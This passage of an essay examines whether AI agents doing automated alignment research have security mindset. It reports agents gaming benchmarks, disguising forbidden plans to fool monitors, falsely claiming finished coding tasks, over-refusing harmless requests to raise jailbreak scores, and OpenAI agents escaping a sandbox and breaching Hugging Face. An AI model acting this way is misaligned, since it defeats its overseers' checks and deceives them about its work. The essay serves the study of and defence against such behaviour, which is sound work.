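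When the success of an attack can be checked automatically, developers can train a model on its successes even if they are rare. Suppose a model breaks a certain kind of system once in every 1,000 tries. If its developers run 100,000 tries overnight, they will have about 100 successful ones to train on, without anyone having looked at the failures. The model can learn from these without a theory of why they worked.

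Success at writing secure software is harder to check because a program is secure only if every attack fails. Developers can write tests for the attacks they know about. The average SusVibes task has 67 tests of whether the code works and between three and four security tests, nearly all of which exist because somebody had already found the flaw. A model trained on such tests would learn to avoid those flaws but might do nothing about others. Its score would rise either way, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

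Developers could get around the shortage of tests by using an attacking model as the checker. One model writes a program, another tries to break in, and the first is rewarded when the second fails. However, the first model would only learn to resist attacks that the second can find. If this works, models should get better at writing secure software as they get better at attacking it, but with a delay that could leave anyone running the software exposed in the meantime.

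The evidence for this account is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more than twice as much working code in SWE-agent as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its share of secure solutions on comparable tasks was only 1.3 times as high. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current training improves function much more than security. However, the rates of working code and of secure code both rose by about 14 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so whatever OpenAI changed helped with security too.

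AI agents are not clearly improving faster at attacking software than at ordinary programming. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks they can complete doubles every 4.7 months. For software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using data from the non-profit METR. Both kinds of work are easy to check, so we would expect similar rates if models improve fastest at skills that can be checked automatically. The more important prediction of that argument is that skills without an automatic check will fall behind both, which neither doubling time tests.

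### What a test of deep security would need

None of these benchmarks measures deep security, and no other published test seems to. On a cyber range, the agent attacks a network somebody else designed, and in SusVibes it writes a feature somebody else specified. An agent that decided the website in the Django task should store no passwords would fail the ordinary tests, just as a student in Bonn who proposed using the university's login would have scored zero.

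To measure deep security, researchers would have to leave the design open. They could describe what people want from a system like Topaz's trading drones and let the model decide how the drones find prices and when they may spend money. The system would have to be new enough that it has no standard design, and they would have to keep the task private so that no model could have seen a solution in training.

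The model would submit a working design with an argument for its safety. The researchers could test the argument by violating its assumptions one at a time and measuring how much damage attackers can then do. If the argument assumes that nobody can read the disk, they let the attackers read it. If it assumes honest price data, they let the attackers supply some of the prices. A password system with seven hidden keys would fail once the attackers could read the disk, while one that stored hashes of strong passwords would hold up fairly well. The test would directly measure whether the design's safety rests on fewer assumptions, without a panel judging its elegance.

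Some assumptions won't be in the argument because the designer never noticed them. To find those, the researchers would need attackers, ideally both people and models, who have seen the finished design and have a fixed budget. They could attack the same designs again a year later with better models, which would show which designs had survived only because the first attackers missed their flaws.

The test should also measure whether a model can find the weak assumption in someone else's design, so it should include sound designs as well as faulty ones. If 20 of 40 designs contain a planted mistake, a model that objects to all 40 will flag all 20 faulty designs but be useless as a reviewer. Half the runs should mention security and half should not, to separate what the model can do from what it does without being asked.

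The researchers would first have to check that engineers with a record of designing systems that last do better on the test than other good programmers. The test would also be expensive, since every score requires skilled attackers, and the budget might cover only a few dozen designs. That would be too few to distinguish two similar models, but enough to detect a model that writes excellent code and never questions the design.

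## What current models do as alignment researchers

Until somebody runs such a test, the most direct evidence on whether AI systems question a design comes from experiments in which they do alignment research. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a large experiment with such agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in August and benefits if its models look good at this work, but the code and benchmarks are public.

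### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues picked ten alignment failures that researchers already have benchmarks for. For each failure they chose a small model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train the failure out of it:

1. Four assistant agents read the literature on the failure and write a shared survey.
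2. Five research agents work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or learn from the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

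The five agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. Most teams tried more than 150 methods.

Three to five benchmarks determine a method's score. For each benchmark $b$, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed. It then takes the geometric mean over all $n$ benchmarks:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}\qquad\qquad \text{total}=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\text{closed}(b)\Big)^{1/n}$$

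A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an arithmetic mean of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The program also disqualifies a method if the trained model does clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

| Failure | What the small model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
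|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how its work is scored | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
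| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Whether the improvements carried over

These percentages come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so Chen and colleagues also tested the methods in other ways.

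For each failure, Chen and colleagues held back a benchmark from the agents. They stored it under a separate user account whose files the agents had no permission to read, so they didn't have to trust the agents not to look. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark in all ten cases. But the researchers deliberately chose benchmarks that test the same mechanism in new material. A fix for lying under pressure could therefore pass this test and do nothing about lying on instruction, which is a different mechanism.

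They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held up. These models were still fairly small, with at most about 14 billion parameters.

The most demanding test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario meant to bring out the failure and holds a conversation of one, three or five turns with the trained model. Another copy of Sonnet 4.6 then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. Chen and colleagues had used the held-back benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, but they did not use the audits to choose anything, so the audits are their cleanest evidence.

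The published results are detailed enough to compare the audits with the benchmarks for two failures. In three-turn conversations, the best method against prompt injection lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86 percent of the gap to a perfect 1, similar to the 79 percent it closed on the benchmarks. The best method against deception lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, closing 28 percent of the gap, compared with 82 percent on the benchmarks. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the second model plainly still behaved badly in many conversations.

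### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

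Each person wrote a proposal, which Chen and colleagues implemented and tested without showing the person a score or letting them fix what went wrong. The agents could try about 150 methods and learn from every result. Anthropic illustrates the comparison with deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent. But the agents' figure is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the people's is an average of all six ideas.

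Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they point out that the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 13 points above the true value. Noise of that size couldn't account for the whole difference on deception, though it could account for a smaller one. To find out whether the agents have better judgement or just more attempts, researchers would have to let people run experiments too. That would be expensive, since Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding graphics processors.

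In another experiment, 30 teams of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that started without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, which may be true for this kind of task. However, the agents tend to converge on similar methods wherever they start. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique with a well-known precedent. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Converging is an efficient way to refine a technique, but if all its variants share a false assumption, the agents may never test an alternative.

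### What the agents were optimising

Most of this work is average-case optimization. The agents receive a set of scores and look for training methods that raise them, much as the engineer with the spam filter does. The study's benchmarks average about 200 test examples. By the rule of three, a model that passed all 200 could still fail up to 1.5 percent of the time, or 15,000 times in a million conversations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

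Their smaller experiments show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks. They gave one team a single prompt injection benchmark to improve, and its best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other. It closed 69 percent of the gap on the held-back benchmark, so the improvement did carry over to a benchmark the team couldn't see, but nobody could have predicted where it would.

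Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. On average, their winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they hadn't worked on. The easiest way to raise these scores was to make the model refuse more requests. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for methods that didn't. In the most extreme case, the trained model helped with only 6 percent of harmless requests.

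Using several benchmarks at once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search and allowed only methods that a judging model considered surprising. The best score rose from 23 to 34 percent, but the method that achieved it did worse in the audits than the earlier winner and barely better than the untrained model. When they did the same for power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41 percent, but behaviour in the audits became much safer. These are single runs, but in both cases the benchmark score was a poor guide to which method to use.

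The audits are closer to worst-case evaluation, because the auditor looks for failures and the judge counts the worst moment. They still fall short of an adaptive attack. The auditor is told which failure to look for but not how the researchers trained the model, and it has at most five turns. The final figure is also an average over conversations. An attacker who studied a particular method might find a question that defeats it every time. Most of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had survived their builders' own attacks.

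### Who thought of the loopholes

Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten failures at once in two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. These agents used audit scores directly, and each trained model had to go through 548 adversarial conversations. Before starting, the researchers worked out how a model could get a better audit score without being safer:

- It could produce gibberish, which the judge would consider harmless.
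- It could recognise that it was being audited and behave well only then.
- It could improve on some failures while getting worse on others.
- It could refuse harmless requests.

The researchers added checks that submissions had to pass, including one for refusing too many harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points out of 100 but failed the refusal check, as did every submission that scored between 22 and 48. The best submission that passed all the checks got 22 and was right at the refusal limit. Without the refusal check, the search would have picked the 48-point submission, and the researchers might have thought it was more than twice as good as the 22-point one.

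Ordinary paranoia clearly succeeded here, but it came from Chen and colleagues, and the agents worked within the limits the researchers set. The agents kept running into the refusal loophole because it led to higher scores. There would have been no check for a fifth loophole that the researchers hadn't imagined, and the agents would have had no reason to report it.

Some of the agents did anticipate how training could go wrong. The untrained deception model would say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but changed its answer when a user offered a tip for a different one or planted a false claim in the text. One agent wrote in its paper that teaching the model to ignore added text could make it ignore all added instructions, including reasonable ones about format. The agent therefore trained it on pairs of examples that were identical except that the planted claim was true in one and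 false in the other, so the model could do well only by paying attention to whether the claim was true.

That is the right kind of question to ask about a training method. It's unclear how much the agent foresaw on its own, because the capability check penalises this side effect and the agent had seen the results of many earlier methods. The best human idea for fixing the same failure included a similar safeguard, which was to add examples where the pressure pushed towards the truth. The person who proposed it had no scores to learn from.

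The agents also looked for loopholes on their own account. After each run, a model read the records of the agents' work, and Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. Out of 1,601 methods, it confirmed 39 attempts to cheat, or 2.4 percent. Some fell into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, the agent simply retested an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model."
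- In ten, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid the monitor's attention.
- In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky retest, and none became a reported result. The true number may be higher, since the reviewers could count only the cases they recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the reviewers caught most cases because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

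The attempts to fool the reviewer show an agent working out what a defence checks and how to get past it. Attackers think this way, so the agents seem to have the ability in some form. They used it on their supervisors' rules, but the published examples don't show them applying it as persistently to their own training methods.

### Training a commercial model

The agents in the main experiment were much more capable than the models they trained. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

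This is impressive, but the figures don't show that 2,400 examples can nearly replace Anthropic's normal training. The audits were an independent test in the main experiment, but here the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say their finding covers only the ten failures they worked on and does not apply directly to alignment overall. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

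### A more cautious title

Chen and colleagues later renamed the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The main results stayed the same, but the claims about them became more modest:

| First version | Later version |
|---|---|
| The agents can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures | They can mitigate "well-characterized" ones |
| The methods preserve general capability | They "largely" preserve it |
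| The people developed methods | They developed "one-shot" methods |

The word "largely" matters because the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of the failures. These methods passed the capability check because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The first version gave these figures in an appendix, so the revision brought the summary into line with the data. Anthropic's account of the study says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong.

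Chen and colleagues also reworded a sentence which said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The original overlooked that people choose the benchmarks and that another model grades the answers on some of them. "Well-characterized" is more useful because it limits the claim to failures that somebody has already noticed, defined and learned to measure. Security mindset matters most in the work of finding and defining those failures and learning to measure them.

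### Research with and without an answer key

Earlier experiments had the same advantage. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced measured failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents the more open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

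When a strong model learns from a weak one, the usual measure is how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and what it could do if it learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents closed 97 percent of that gap in 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000, and outperformed human researchers. The problem was open because nobody knew the best method, but researchers could check any proposed method against correct answers. People supervising an AI on questions they can't answer themselves would have no such answers to compare its work with.

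It can be hard to tell what AI agents have achieved, even when they are given a score to improve. In three case studies of automated alignment research, each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes described in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often formed biased or incorrect impressions. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when. The scores often didn't measure what mattered about the alignment question, and the agents often misunderstood the question too. Three cases are few, but the pattern is what you would expect if agents were better at raising a score than at remembering its purpose.

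Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, offers a division that helps to explain these results:

- *Empirical* research designs and runs experiments, given some notion of what researchers are aiming for.
- *Conceptual* research uses theory and judgement to work out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- *Direct* work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

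He counts the design of benchmarks as conceptual, even though the people who run experiments usually do it too. By this division, Chen and colleagues did much of the conceptual work when they chose the ten failures, selected the benchmarks and thought of the loopholes. The agents did empirical research, and Sonnet 5 did direct work on the early version of Opus 4.8.

Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to automate empirical research first, since it needs much the same abilities as ordinary AI research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no clear signal of progress. He also thinks developers may be better at designing sensible training than at measuring alignment. If so, optimising for the best available measure could produce a less aligned system than following their best guess about how to train it. The sycophancy run, where the benchmark score rose and the audit results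 got worse, is a small example of how that could happen.

His essay doesn't frame this in terms of security mindset, but the skill fits most naturally into conceptual research, where someone has to ask how a model could satisfy a measure without being safe, and which assumptions connect the measure to the behaviour people care about. Security mindset also matters in direct work, where a reviewer reading training data needs to ask what else the data might teach. It matters least when an agent is running an experiment that someone else has designed well, though it could still help the agent notice that a good result has a mundane explanation or comes from a mistake.

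### Finding the flaw in a proposal

The August study didn't test whether agents can find a flaw in a safety proposal that its author believes is sound. Its monitor read every proposal, but it compared each one with a short list of rules and the agent's own description of the method. Gan and colleagues (2026) came closer with a benchmark for detecting and fixing sabotage in machine learning code. But looking for sabotage means checking whether the code does what it should, and a safety proposal can fail even if all its code works as intended. The breaker's role in the Alignment Research Center's game does require finding flaws in safety proposals, though a model might remember the published answers.

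Chen and colleagues' material would make an easy first test. Researchers could show a model several training methods with their benchmark scores, ask which will do badly in the audits and why, and then run the audits to check its answer. The methods would be new, so the model couldn't have read the results, and the sycophancy example shows that the highest score isn't always the right answer. A model might do well by learning that certain kinds of method tend to fail, so the researchers should also include kinds it has never seen. They would also have to check its reasons, for instance by changing the feature it blames and repeating the audit.

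## What follows if security reasoning lags behind engineering

Suppose AI models turn out to be much better at running experiments than at finding flaws in safety proposals. Problems would build up gradually while most measurements looked good.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check the results. In what he calls number-go-up work, they only ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether the data fit a hypothesis or whether the mathematics is right. Conceptual research, which would include asking what a safety scheme assumes, has no such check, so he expects people to have the most trouble evaluating it. Much of making models more capable is number-go-up work, which AI systems can take over early.

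Better AI systems can help both build their successors and make them safe. Carlsmith fears that development will speed up enormously while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor. He thinks the people doing that work won't have enough time unless developers deliberately hold back.

### More schemes than anyone can check

When OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, and by 2025 there were about six times as many, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Nobody knows how many of them could reliably find the flaw in a new safety scheme.

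Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scheme in ten is sound, meaning it would survive a determined search for flaws, and that the reviewers able to judge this can examine 20 schemes a month. All the sound schemes and some unsound ones score well on the benchmarks. The reviewers pick 20 of the high scorers at random.

| | People propose schemes | Agents propose schemes | Agents also tune them to the benchmarks |
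|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes a month | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound schemes | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Unsound schemes that score well | 18 | 360 | 1,620 |
| Share of high scorers that are sound | 36% | 36% | 11% |
| Sound schemes that reviewers confirm | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The agents produce 20 times as many sound schemes as people did, but the reviewers still confirm only seven a month. If the agents also tune each scheme until it scores well, a high score becomes weak evidence that the scheme is sound, and the reviewers confirm only two a month despite having more sound schemes to find.

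Two confirmed schemes a month may be enough, because a company only has to use one. The shortage matters if each new model needs a new scheme, or if the company is in a hurry and uses the top-scoring scheme before the reviewers have checked it. Better ideas from the agents would also help. If half of their schemes were sound, the reviewers would confirm ten or eleven a month even with the tuned scores.

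Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems will also slow the automation of other research, including research on making AI more capable, so companies will work hard to solve them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought the comparison might not hold, because developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue and try again if a project fails. For alignment research, they have to rely on their own fallible judgement, and one bad failure might be permanent. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

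### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

The table assumes that reviewers are right about every scheme they examine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research will tend to contain the errors that reviewers miss, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. Every round ends with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy the new model, and it helps to assess its successor.

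Two parts of this assessment are especially hard to check. First, nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about what the powerful AI would do. Second, they must combine many results that could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues call such work *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Both tasks depend mainly on finding the unchecked assumption between the evidence and the conclusion, which is a use of security mindset, though Bowkis and colleagues don't describe it that way.

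Suppose an agent writes ten papers presenting evidence that the next model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But all ten might rely on the same framework for understanding how agents behave. If that framework has a 5 percent chance of being false, and every paper is wrong when it is false, then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. Treating the papers as independent is the same mistake as relying on seven keys that are all hidden on one disk.

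Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to catch:

- Agents may make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for instance, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and links between the results become harder to spot.
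- A solution for very advanced AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

The remaining reason is that developers train agents partly on whether people approve of their work. Suppose an agent's research contains 80 mistakes that reviewers would notice and 20 that they wouldn't, and training removes nine in ten of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others. The research improves, from 100 mistakes to 28. But reviewers will find only eight of those, so they will trust the research more than before, even though the other 20 are all still there.

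Current models sometimes pass off bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. They accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, so their main claim, that the errors reviewers miss will be worse in automated research, rests on argument and has not yet been measured. They suggest measuring it by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

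In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity forced them to give it up. The delay did little harm. But developers might discover a mistake about alignment only after they had deployed a misaligned model because of it.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks AI systems can safely automate the alignment research that people know how to check, and that developers can then use this labour to study how to check the rest. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of roughly this kind, using questions that an expert can judge and a layperson can't. Researchers would give laypeople different kinds of AI help and see which kind brought their answers closest to the expert's. But Carlsmith himself finds it hard to imagine such help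 enabling ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory. And even if the method worked on questions that experts can answer, it might not work on questions that nobody can.

### Recognising who has the skill

A company with a long queue of unchecked schemes would want to hire more reviewers, but Yudkowsky thinks most companies couldn't tell whom to hire. In his second dialogue, published by MIRI, the character Coral borrows Paul Graham's argument that people with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but the heads of most big companies lack it. They can't hire another Steve Jobs, so they end up with somebody who is good at sounding like him. Coral worries that people with only ordinary paranoia would also struggle to pick out an adviser with the deeper skill.

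She imagines a founder who tells investors that his system will reject more than nine thousand common passwords and shows a slide listing 36 of them. The investors are impressed, especially the one who sees his own password on the slide. In her view, nobody in the room can tell that the founder has only copied a security measure that looks serious.

Suppose one applicant in 20 has the skill and the company can't tell which. If it hires three, it has a 14 percent chance of getting at least one good reviewer, and a lone good reviewer could lose every argument to the other two. Coral doesn't think a single good adviser would be enough, because an outsider has to win a dispute each time she wants something made safer. For a project as hard as a secure operating system, Coral would want three experienced professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder.

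Amber hopes that a few tips might at least raise the chance of secure trading drones from 0 to 10 percent. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, they become 200,000 to 1, and his chance of success rises from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent. For a project that starts with a 15 percent chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise the chance to about 47 percent.

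The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the million, which Coral made up. If the odds against Topaz were only 20 to 1, the same advice would raise his chance from about 5 percent to 20 percent, and Amber would be right to send Coral to see him.

A reader who commented on the dialogue described a medical equipment company that got round the hiring problem by putting one of its own developers in charge of security, letting him hire consultants, and sending him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years, he could judge the consultants' work and hire real security people. One anecdote can't show how often this succeeds, but it suggests that an ordinary capable person can learn to recognise the skill, though slowly. The same reader knew of another company whose security staff gave up and left because nobody listened to them.

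A developer choosing an AI model to review safety schemes is in much the same position as Amber, and may prefer a model that sounds worried over one that finds the assumption that matters. Testing models on schemes with planted flaws would help, as long as someone with the skill designs the flaws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their abilities, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to find out how the test graded them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer two interpretations of the incident in a September essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

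Alignment researchers have mostly seen the break-in as a failure of the models' aims. They expect such failures to become more common and more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to reason covertly. Many security practitioners instead blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions and don't regard the break-in as a milestone in hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the practitioners that known methods would have prevented this incident, but they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want much more investment in *AI control* (measures outside the model that limit what it can do) and expect extra money to achieve more there than in alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

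If the practitioners are right, ordinary paranoia or an enforced checklist would have been enough, so the incident is poor evidence that AI developers lack a rare talent. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their *sandbox*, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay had the benefit of hindsight, and agents that knew about the monitors might have behaved differently. It is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI was missing in July than of how well the monitors would work against agents determined to evade them.

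In September, another model reached the internet through a mistake in OpenAI's network settings. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, so they worked on a new case, but the model had still found a hole the engineers had overlooked. This incident is the strongest evidence that the problem is one of alignment, because a company can fix each hole and still be in trouble if its models keep looking for the next one.

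### Why the lag might matter less

The Hugging Face agents were, if anything, too good at finding weaknesses. This fits results on simulated networks, where models have quickly become capable attackers. If models' attack skills develop first, developers can use them to test containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. So reviewers for containment need not be scarce.

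This works because an escape is easy to check. It is harder to check whether a training method will make a future model dishonest, so strong attackers don't remove the shortage of people or models able to judge such claims.

Sometimes a model has the ability to find flaws but doesn't use it. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its work that it hadn't mentioned but identified as soon as they asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told the magazine that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work, because doing so would lose them reward. A separate copy of the model, rewarded for finding faults, would not have that problem, but it would still share the first copy's blind spots. A reviewing model from another developer, or a person, might therefore be worth the extra cost.

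An organisation also doesn't need every member to be skilled in security. Software companies employ specialists because most of their programmers aren't security experts, and an AI developer could train a specialist model even if its general-purpose models lagged. But somebody would have to recognise a good specialist and give its objections some weight.

Developers can also find and fix flaws once a model is in use. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not caught, while only a limited group inside the company was using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about "rogue" agents, which the public learned about while they were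 far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

This is a fair description of the record so far and the best reason to doubt that the lag will end in disaster, but it holds only if dangerous flaws keep showing up first in small, visible forms. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and is optimistic about automating it, has conceded that the field is still working on "easy mode" because its models aren't yet superhuman. Transformer also raises the possibility that models will pass their blind spots on to the models they help to train. Models that tend to check their work carefully could start making it look carefully checked instead, and users would then see fewer failures even though just as many occurred.

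### Matching the response to the lag

When people or models can find flaws but don't look for them, someone has to make them look, and safety cases are well suited to this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

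The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives more detail in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026):

1. The team running the training writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for holes and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
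3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can stop the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem could undermine the case, such as a fresh security hole, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report gives a colleague the breaker's job from the Alignment Research Center's game, and a single veto gives a worried leader the authority that Coral's adviser lacked. But whoever writes the report may share the training team's assumptions, and the leaders may not be able to tell a fatal objection from a minor one. The procedure therefore addresses neglect well but is a weak remedy for missing ability. The guidelines also don't cover the deployment of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.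 In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making companies liable for what their agents do, which would address the same neglect from outside the company. A company that has to pay for a break-in has more reason to enforce its own checklist.

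If the developers lack security skill but a successful attack would be obvious, they can pay people to break the system. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue proposed releasing a test version of the drones and offering money to anyone who could cheat it. Another suggested paying $10 million for each demonstrated hole. The developers then don't have to recognise security skill in others, because Topaz doesn't need good judgement to see that his drone has given away its cash. However, another reader pointed out that companies running such schemes often refuse to pay for bugs that the person in charge doesn't think are serious. Someone would have to set the payment rules beforehand and let an independent party apply them.

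Outside scrutiny is more useful when a developer can't judge its own reviewers or has reasons not to listen to them. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. As Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports, Apollo will have a team of six working inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

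- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give it away if they did.

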